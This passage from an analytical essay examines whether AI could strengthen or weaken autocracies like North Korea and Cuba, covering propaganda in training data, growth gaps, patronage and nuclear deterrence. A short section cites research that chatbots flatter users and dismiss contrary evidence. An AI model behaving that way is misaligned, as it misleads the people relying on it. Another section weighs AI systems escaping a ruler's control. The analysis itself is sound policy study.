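But the program's data comes from people who may have reasons to distort it. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that local officials may report fewer incidents when their superiors want stability and more threats when they want vigilance. In 2022, local officials in China's Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anyone in Beijing who trusted that data would have mistaken the effects of a banking scandal for a Covid outbreak.

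Propaganda can also get into a model's training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that state control of media affects what models tell their users. They explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that a typical training set contained 41 times as much Chinese state-produced news as Chinese-language Wikipedia. When they trained an open model on additional state-coordinated text, it called China a democracy instead of an autocracy. They also asked GPT-5.5 about politics in 38 countries. The less free a country's media, the more often answers in its own language were more favorable to its rulers than answers in English.

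This effect would probably be weaker for Cuba and North Korea. Each of the 38 countries contains at least 70% of its language's speakers, but most Spanish speakers live outside Cuba, and most Korean text online comes from the South. A foreign model might therefore give Díaz-Canel franker advice than CecilIA, which the University of Havana trained on Cuban texts. Kim would have to take advice from a system that had learned about his country largely from South Koreans.

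A well-informed model may still flatter its user. Researchers quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* found that chatbots tend to defer to users and dismiss evidence against their beliefs. They studied ordinary users, some prone to delusion, so the findings may not apply to a head of state with a specially built system. But the engineers who build that system work for him, and if they fear him, they can keep adjusting it until he likes the answers.

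*Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay by Farrell, Newman and Wallace, argued that AI could weaken autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), Henry Farrell described such arguments as claims about what was plausible and pointed to Yang's research as better evidence. But Yang tested censorship software, and it is still an open question whether AI gives dictators worse advice than their ministers do.

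A ruler can also lose power to an adviser that is usually right. Suppose he asks AI which generals to promote and finds after a few years that its choices are better than his own. Once he approves its lists without changes, the system, or whoever adjusts it, is choosing his generals.

### Delegating force but keeping policy

Imagine one ruler who lets AI run his police and guards but decides policy himself, and another who keeps both in human hands.

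A ruler with AI guards could expect them to obey an order to fire on a crowd, which no ruler who relies on people can be sure of. He could also do things that would otherwise provoke a coup, such as halving his officers' pay. If he really controlled the system, he would have more personal authority than any of North Korea's Kims has had.

A ruler with human guards has to keep bargaining with his coalition. But he understands the people he depends on, and he can bribe them, frighten them or set them against one another. He also avoids a risk of using AI police, which is that a single software flaw could make them all change sides.

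The first ruler keeps his authority only if he can tell when the system stops following his orders, and can then correct it or do without it. He would need engineers he trusted and a reserve of human troops, which would bring back some of the cost and coup risk he had hoped to escape. Kim might manage this for a few units around the capital, but Díaz-Canel, whose government struggles to supply electricity, almost certainly could not.

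Policy and force are also hard to separate. If a ruler orders the arrest of everyone dangerous, the software's threshold for "dangerous" determines whether the police detain 100 people or 10,000. Whoever sets that threshold is making policy, even if the ruler signed the order.

A cautious ruler has good reason to let AI watch people while humans still make the arrests and command the troops. China does roughly this with censorship, where software flags messages and people judge the difficult cases. AI surveillance helps the ruler find his enemies, but he still depends on people to act on what it finds.

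Bashar al-Assad of Syria came close to delegating the use of force while keeping control over policy, though to foreign allies rather than machines. He stayed in office only as long as those allies could fight for him.

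## Would a productivity gap created by AI be harder to survive than past gaps?

The two Koreas had similar incomes until about the early 1970s, and it took half a century for the average South Korean to become 28 times richer than the average North Korean. If AI greatly sped up growth in the countries that lead in it, a gap of that size could open within one ruler's reign.

When one country's income per person pulls away from another's at a rate r each year, the time from equal incomes to a 28-fold gap is

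years = ln 28 / ln(1 + r)

| How fast the gap widens each year | Years from equal incomes to a 28-fold gap | Years for a 28-fold gap to double |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (the Koreas, 2016–2024) | 97 | 20 |
| 7% | 49 | 10 |
| 20% (hypothetical) | 18 | 4 |
| 30% (hypothetical) | 13 | 3 |

At 7%, the gap grows about as fast as it did historically. A North Korean official who started work when the two countries were level would retire around the time the gap reached its present size. At 30%, he would still be in his thirties when that happened. Speed matters because the ruler needs time to respond, whether by finding a new patron, building a new weapon or training a different kind of police.

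North Korea has already survived while two of its neighbours, South Korea and China, rapidly outgrew it. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, lists both among several Asian economies that have had double-digit growth while catching up with richer countries. But no large economy has grown by 20% or 30% a year for decades, so the last two rows of the table have no precedent.

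### Will AI make rich countries grow that fast?

Economists' and AI researchers' forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

A rich country can build a factory in a year or two but needs about twenty years to raise another worker. If AI could do the worker's job, the country could spend its extra output on chips and robots, which would produce more output to reinvest in the same way. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether this could make growth about ten times faster, as the Industrial Revolution did, and considers nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks. Epoch AI's summary of this review, *Explosive Growth from AI*, puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive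 growth (more than 30% a year) this century at about even.

Bottlenecks are the most common reason to doubt that AI would create an unusually large gap. Suppose AI could instantly do half of the work in an economy, while the other half still needed people. If everyone moved to the work that still needed people, output would double and then stop rising. If that doubling were spread over 20 years, growth would be only 3.5% a year.

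Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, tried to allow for this in GATE, a simulation of the world economy. They found that growth could pass 20% a year once AI could do 30% of tasks. They then also assumed that AI developers earned only part of the value of their research, that investors didn't know how far automation would go, and that workers couldn't change jobs. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

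Potlogea and Ho don't trust GATE's exact figures. In its default version, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. The world also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, when a $500 billion project counted as huge. If investors spend far less than that, the growth will come later or not at all. They conclude that nobody should be confident either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

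Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American output by less than 2% in total over ten years. Goldman Sachs was more optimistic. In a passage quoted in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), the bank said AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade after most businesses adopt it.

Under the lower forecasts, AI might not widen the Korean gap. North Korea's economy grew by 3.5% in 2025. If South Korea would otherwise grow by 2% a year, an extra 1.5 percentage points from AI would only raise its growth to the North's rate. If AI instead raised the South's growth to 12%, the gap would widen by about 8% a year and reach 280-fold in roughly 29 years.

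Growth figures published up to 2026 look closer to the low forecasts. The American economy grew by 2% to 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, about its usual rate. The Bank of Korea estimates that the gap between the Koreas even narrowed slightly in 2025. A Bank official quoted in The Korea Times credited the North's growth to business with Russia, trade with China and state projects, none of which has much to do with AI.

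These figures can't settle the dispute. An effect of a few tenths of a point would be too small to distinguish from the usual fluctuations in national statistics, and nobody has convincingly separated AI's contribution from that of other factors. The high forecasts also depend on AI systems that can do a large share of all jobs, including physical ones, so a few years of ordinary growth are weak evidence about the 2030s.

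### What would foreigners still pay for?

A larger productivity gap would not necessarily reduce the income of North Korea's or Cuba's rulers. They earn it by selling specific goods and services to specific buyers, and AI would affect each of these sales differently.

North Korea's fake remote workers are probably the most exposed. Techopedia describes a World Bank and University of Oxford study of customer service businesses in India. Firms that adopted AI hired slightly more people at first, then needed fewer workers without AI skills over the next few years, and the overall effect on hiring was strongly negative. North Korea's remote work is illegal, unlike India's, but both depend on foreign companies wanting routine computer work done cheaply from a distance. A North Korean who can't write code without Claude is selling his employer work that the employer could get directly from Claude.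 AI has helped these workers get jobs so far, but it may later eliminate those jobs.

Soldiers may keep their value for longer. Russia and Ukraine already use drones in huge numbers, and the monthly fee that Russia pays for one North Korean soldier would buy several small attack drones, yet Russia still wanted about 15,000 North Korean combat troops. Armies still need people to hold trenches, carry the wounded and clear mines. Robots that could do all of this cheaply would end the trade in soldiers, though a ceasefire in Ukraine could end it sooner.

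Cuban doctors mostly work in poor countries, where AI will replace people slowly. A program can suggest a diagnosis over the phone, but setting a broken leg takes a person or a robot. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, an essay on how AI might affect poor countries, gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, the employer saves $15,000 a year. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000, the employer loses $48,000. Governments that can hire Cuban nurses for far less than the cost of a robot will do so.

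An AI productivity gap could also raise some of Cuba's and North Korea's income. Cubans in a much richer Florida could send more money home. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) predicts that cheap AI labour would make raw materials and human manual work more valuable, because production would still need them. Cuba has nickel and cobalt, and North Korea has coal and iron ore. Whether the two countries could sell these materials would depend on sanctions.

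### The price of an insider's loyalty

The survival budget depends on p, the payment each member of the ruling coalition expects. A richer outside world might raise p, because a general who sees how an ordinary engineer lives in Seoul could decide that a flat and a car are no longer enough.

But in the earlier selectorate example, the insider compared his pay with a challenger's promise and with an ordinary North Korean income. South Korean incomes were irrelevant to his choice because he couldn't get one by helping to overthrow Kim. They matter more to a diplomat, trader or hacker working abroad, who could defect. The state could respond by sending fewer people abroad, but it would lose income.

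In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, by contrast, people have more reason to remove a ruler the more a reform he blocked would have raised output. The "in between" ruler in the earlier table blocked a reform worth 20% of output, but with the same figures he would give in once the gain passed about 24%. Kim would block larger reforms, because opening the country would leave him with little advantage over a challenger. If μ is 0.05 for him and γ is 20, he blocks any reform worth less than about 61% of output. If AI could multiply the output of an open economy several times, neither ruler could safely refuse it.

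North Korea's history doesn't fit this model well. For decades its people have had far more than 61% to gain from a different system, yet they haven't removed the Kims. The model assumes that citizens know what they are missing and can act together, and the regime works hard to prevent both. Widening the gap from 28-fold to 280-fold might therefore change little, since an official who would abandon the regime for money already has plenty of reason to.

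If AI creates a productivity gap, richer countries could have goods that a closed country can't easily buy. Kim can import a Mercedes for a loyal general, but he would find it much harder to import a hospital whose machines run on foreign AI and stop working when the supplier cuts off access. If such hospitals added ten healthy years to people's lives in Seoul, a sixty-year-old general might care more about that than about another car. This is speculation, but the kinds of goods available abroad could matter as well as their quantity.

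### Would a patron still want a client?

China could already double North Korea's national income with a gift of less than 0.2% of China's GDP, which is around $19 trillion. If China's economy grew by 20% a year for a decade, it would become about six times larger, and the same gift would cost about 0.03% of GDP. Expense helped to end Soviet support for Cuba, but it would hardly matter to a China that rich.

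A patron that can easily afford to support a client still needs a reason to do so. Drones and missiles that strike accurately from thousands of kilometres away could make North Korea less useful to China as a buffer against American troops. But China would still fear the regime's collapse, and a richer China might be even less willing to put up with the resulting refugees.

AI could also replace some of the services Cuba exports. Cuba paid Hugo Chávez for oil partly by sending doctors and security staff, who helped him stay in power. A future leader in his position could buy surveillance software instead, and perhaps AI clinics. Cuba would then lose a customer, although the leader would depend on whoever supplied the technology.

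A patron may also fall behind, as the Soviet Union and Venezuela did. The effect on North Korea therefore depends more on which country leads in AI than on how far North Korea itself falls behind. If the United States and its allies pulled far ahead, Russia and perhaps China could come under pressure and run short of money. If China led, North Korea might have the richest patron in the world.

AI could become a form of patronage. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the first countries to industrialise left the others behind, and describes technology exports as a route to American dominance. A country that exports AI can also supply it cheaply to client states and later withdraw it.

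### Could AI make it cheap to disarm North Korea?

North Korea's warheads protect Kim only as long as his enemies doubt that they could destroy them all before he could launch any. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned in 2017 that technology was making such strikes easier. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary for the Belfer Center, estimates that better guidance raised a submarine-launched American warhead's chance of destroying a hardened missile silo from about 9% in 1985 to about 90% in 2017. Better satellites, drones and ground sensors were also making mobile missiles harder to hide. Lieber and Press expected that powerful countries could protect their arsenals but weaker ones would struggle.

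Lieber and Press used North Korea as their example for mobile missiles and calculated how much of its road network remote sensors could watch. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, found the analysis impressive but pointed out that it can't be applied directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China, as Lieber and Press admit in a footnote. This caveat doesn't weaken the analysis for North Korea, which is small.

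But Ludvik also notes that small nuclear arsenals have never been secure. In several crises, stronger countries have considered destroying them but have never done so. He attributes this restraint mainly to the damage the weaker side's conventional weapons could do, and also to alliances, norms and geography. North Korea has artillery within range of Seoul and a border with China, and AI wouldn't remove either.

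Finding a missile on a truck is also expensive. MacDonald's *Hide and Seek* (2021) simulated radar satellites tracking mobile launchers. An attacker would need at least 50 satellites, and the system would cost a few hundred billion dollars. The defender could defeat the system with cheap countermeasures, some of which it would already have.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have both worked on AI and national security, apply similar reasoning to AI in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. They consider three ways an attacker could prevent nuclear retaliation: destroying the weapons, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or intercepting the missiles in flight. AI could help with all three by searching satellite images for launchers far faster than human analysts, finding flaws in military networks and telling real warheads from decoys. But the defender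 could put netting over its roads, build dummy launchers and drive the real ones faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

They also stress that nobody can rehearse such an attack. A general can't test a computer virus on North Korea's real command network without risking the war he wants to avoid. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. A president would need much the same trust in AI to attack North Korea.

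Missile defence may be the least promising of the three. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles and could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. That cost is roughly 100 times North Korea's annual national income, and the system would not protect Seoul, which is in range of much simpler weapons.

South Korea has its own plan to destroy North Korean missiles before launch, using conventional weapons. Bowers and Hiim report that it planned to spend $27.86 billion on these and related weapons from 2020 to 2024, up from $7.12 billion in its plan for 2016 to 2020. The 2020 to 2024 plan averages about $5.6 billion a year, or a sixth of North Korea's national income in 2025. They found that North Korea was already making its missiles harder to destroy and intercept in response.

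North Korea is also expanding its nuclear arsenal. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) counts more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. An attacker who couldn't tell which launchers held nuclear-armed missiles would have to target all of them. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by RAND, an American research organisation, which concluded that North Korea wants at least 300 to 500 nuclear weapons.

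More warheads can cancel out a great improvement in the attack. Suppose AI let an attacker destroy 95% of North Korea's warheads on the ground and intercept 95% of the rest. Each warhead would have a 0.25% chance of getting through. With 50 warheads, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9975^50 ≈ 12%

With 300 warheads, the chance rises to 53%.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks AI could overcome such obstacles by the mid-2030s, largely by making military equipment cheaper. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a defender can't keep up. But much of the price of military equipment pays for engineering, paperwork and testing, which AI could do. If an interceptor cost only $100,000, building more would make sense, and the leading country could afford tens of thousands of them in orbit, along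 with satellites to track submarines and launchers. Smaller and more accurate warheads could also cut the death toll of a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which he thinks would make leaders more willing to order one.

His figures don't quite support savings on that scale. He predicts that AI could cut costs tenfold, which would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. His $100,000 interceptor would require a hundredfold cut. He also cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research takes 28% to 48% of spending and administration another 21% to 22%. If AI eliminated both expenses, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from making parts and assembling rockets more cheaply, which he also expects but can't demonstrate yet.

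The cost of weapons matters less for North Korea than for Russia or China. The American economy is about 900 times the size of North Korea's, so the United States could easily outspend it ten to one. The risk that even one warhead gets through matters more, and AI would have to cut that risk almost to zero before an American president could rely on it.

If AI made research fast enough, a rival might find a way around a state's defences, including its nuclear deterrent, before the state could improve them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that even modest changes to American warheads usually take ten years, and that the first of a new class of submarines, begun in 2020, should be finished in 2031. North Korea can put up netting much faster than that, but netting may not stop technology that hasn't been invented yet. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes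 that a nuclear state without comparable AI would eventually lose its power, and that its nuclear weapons would only delay this.

Fear of losing a deterrent could be dangerous even if the deterrent still works. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that nuclear states that think AI could reveal their weapons would have to react to increasingly ambiguous signs of attack. APLN (2026), a network of security experts in the Asia-Pacific, expects AI surveillance to increase the fear of a disarming first strike. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) says this fear could push a government to automate more of its nuclear forces, or to plan to launch as soon as its sensors report incoming missiles.

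This gives even Kim a reason to delegate his most important decision, whether to launch nuclear weapons. A North Korean law of 2022 already calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system, though people may still have to carry it out. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) found some survey evidence, including among policymakers, that automated launch systems make nuclear threats more credible. A ruler who feared an AI-guided attack on his headquarters might want such a system, even though it could start a war by mistake.

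Cuba has no such deterrent to lose. The United States captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas without an AI-driven leap in productivity, and it could probably seize a president in Havana too. An AI gap would make an attack somewhat easier and might reduce American casualties, but the difficulty of attacking was already not the main obstacle. Washington would still have to work out who should govern the island afterwards.

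### Could they copy the technology instead?

Poor countries can download public AI models instead of building their own, which could keep the productivity gap small. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* cites research on 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries, which found that poor countries got the internet only about six years after rich ones. But the same research found a growing gap between rich and poor countries in how much they use new technologies after getting them. The smartphone took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa. An International Monetary Fund paper based on activity on Windows computers found that poor countries also lag in their use of language models.

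The essay explains the delay with a simple model. Employers replace a person with a machine once the machine is cheaper, and machines get cheaper every year. Where wages are low, that moment comes later. The delay in years is

D = h × log₂(c)

where h is the time it takes for machine costs to halve and c is how much worse the ratio of machine costs to wages is in the poor country. If machine costs halve every three years and c is 10, D is about 10 years. If machines cost the same throughout Korea but wages in the North are 28 times lower, D is more than 14 years. Sanctions would lengthen the delay by making machines dearer.

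A fixed delay still opens a large gap when the leaders are growing fast. The essay assumes that a fully automated economy grows by about 18% a year. Ten years of such growth multiplies output by 5.2, so the ratio of the leaders' output to that of a country ten years behind would rise about fivefold. The ratio would then stop rising, because both economies would be growing equally fast.

Rasmus Andersen, an early reader of the essay, objected that many poor countries never finish catching up. Britain was about five times richer than Mali in 1800, early in the Industrial Revolution, and is about 25 times richer now. The essay's author agrees that assuming a fixed delay is probably too optimistic. The argument also depends on robots doing most physical work. If they can't, countries with many young workers could earn income from jobs that machines do badly.

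Economic models of this kind describe private employers and may leave out what matters most to Kim. His government is willing to use a drone even when it costs more than a soldier's wages. It can deprive the rest of the economy of resources to get a few dozen good computers, as it did to get missiles. North Korea could therefore keep up in a few military uses of AI while its farms and factories fell further behind.

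### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought considers a more extreme possibility, in which the leader in AI becomes almost the whole world economy. It calls its conclusions speculative. Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if AI lets output create more workers, bigger economies could grow faster. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

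Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting size of the economy and k sets the speed. Take two countries, one four times as large as the other, and set k so that the larger one starts by growing 5% a year. The smaller one starts at 1.25%. After 10 years the larger economy is 7 times the size of the smaller, after 15 years 13 times, and after 19 years 61 times.

Trade weakens this result, because countries that trade grow together as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow such a bloc, the leader would first need more than half of the world economy. Forethought thinks this is plausible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

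Copying is a more serious obstacle. American companies would want to sell AI and robots abroad, and buyers could take the machines apart to copy them. For the United States to outgrow the world, its government would have to block many of these profitable sales. Forethought doubts that it would do this to other democracies but thinks it might extend the present controls on AI chips to leave authoritarian countries behind. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader argued that copying would get much harder once AI systems did the research, because there would be no human researchers to leak secrets or spy.

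North Korea and Cuba are badly placed in either case. They already trade little with the richest countries, and chip controls aimed at China would affect them too. How much AI they get would depend mainly on what China produces and is willing to share.

### Would the richer countries care?

A much richer world might ignore North Korea and Cuba, because they have little that it would need. The United States has not invaded North Korea in the seventy years since the Korean War, although it could always afford the troops. It decided to blockade Cuba in 2026 after a change of policy in Washington, not after a sudden widening of the income gap.

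If removing a hostile government cost richer countries a thousandth of what it does now, a president might do it for reasons that wouldn't justify a war today, such as a grudge. Humanitarian arguments for intervention could also grow stronger, because leaving 26 million people hungry is harder to defend when feeding them would cost almost nothing.

Shortages of energy and materials might keep the gap from growing so large. Data centres need power stations, and robots need copper and motors, all of which take time to build or mine. Epoch AI thinks such limits are too distant to rule out explosive growth, because the world uses only a small part of the energy and materials it theoretically could. But the time needed to build power stations could slow growth for years, which would give weaker rulers more time to adapt.

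The table compares past gaps with a large gap created by AI. "Harder" means that the regime would find it harder to survive.

| Channel | What happened with past gaps | What a large AI gap could change | Effect on survival | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The Korean gap took about 50 years to reach 28-fold | The same gap could open in 13 to 18 years | Harder | Weak, since no large economy has sustained such growth |
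| Income from abroad | Rulers found new things to sell | Less demand for coders, later perhaps for soldiers and doctors, but more for minerals | Mixed | Weak, with some data on outsourced office work |
| Elite loyalty | Most insiders stayed loyal despite a huge gap | Insiders might want goods that a closed country can't import | Slightly harder | Weak, and past gaps suggest a small effect |
| Patrons | Support ended when patrons ran out of money | Support becomes cheap for a leading patron, but may lose its purpose | Mixed | Moderate that a patron's decline hurts its clients, weak on AI |
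| Attack on North Korea | Nuclear and conventional weapons deterred invasion | Better sensors and cheaper defences could weaken deterrence | Harder | Moderate that sensors are improving, weak that a disarming strike would work |
| Attack on Cuba | American restraint mattered more than Cuban strength | An attack costs fewer American lives | Slightly harder | Weak |
| Copying technology | Poor countries got new technology late and used it less | Free models spread quickly, but robots and chips do not | Mixed | Moderate for past technologies, weak for AI |
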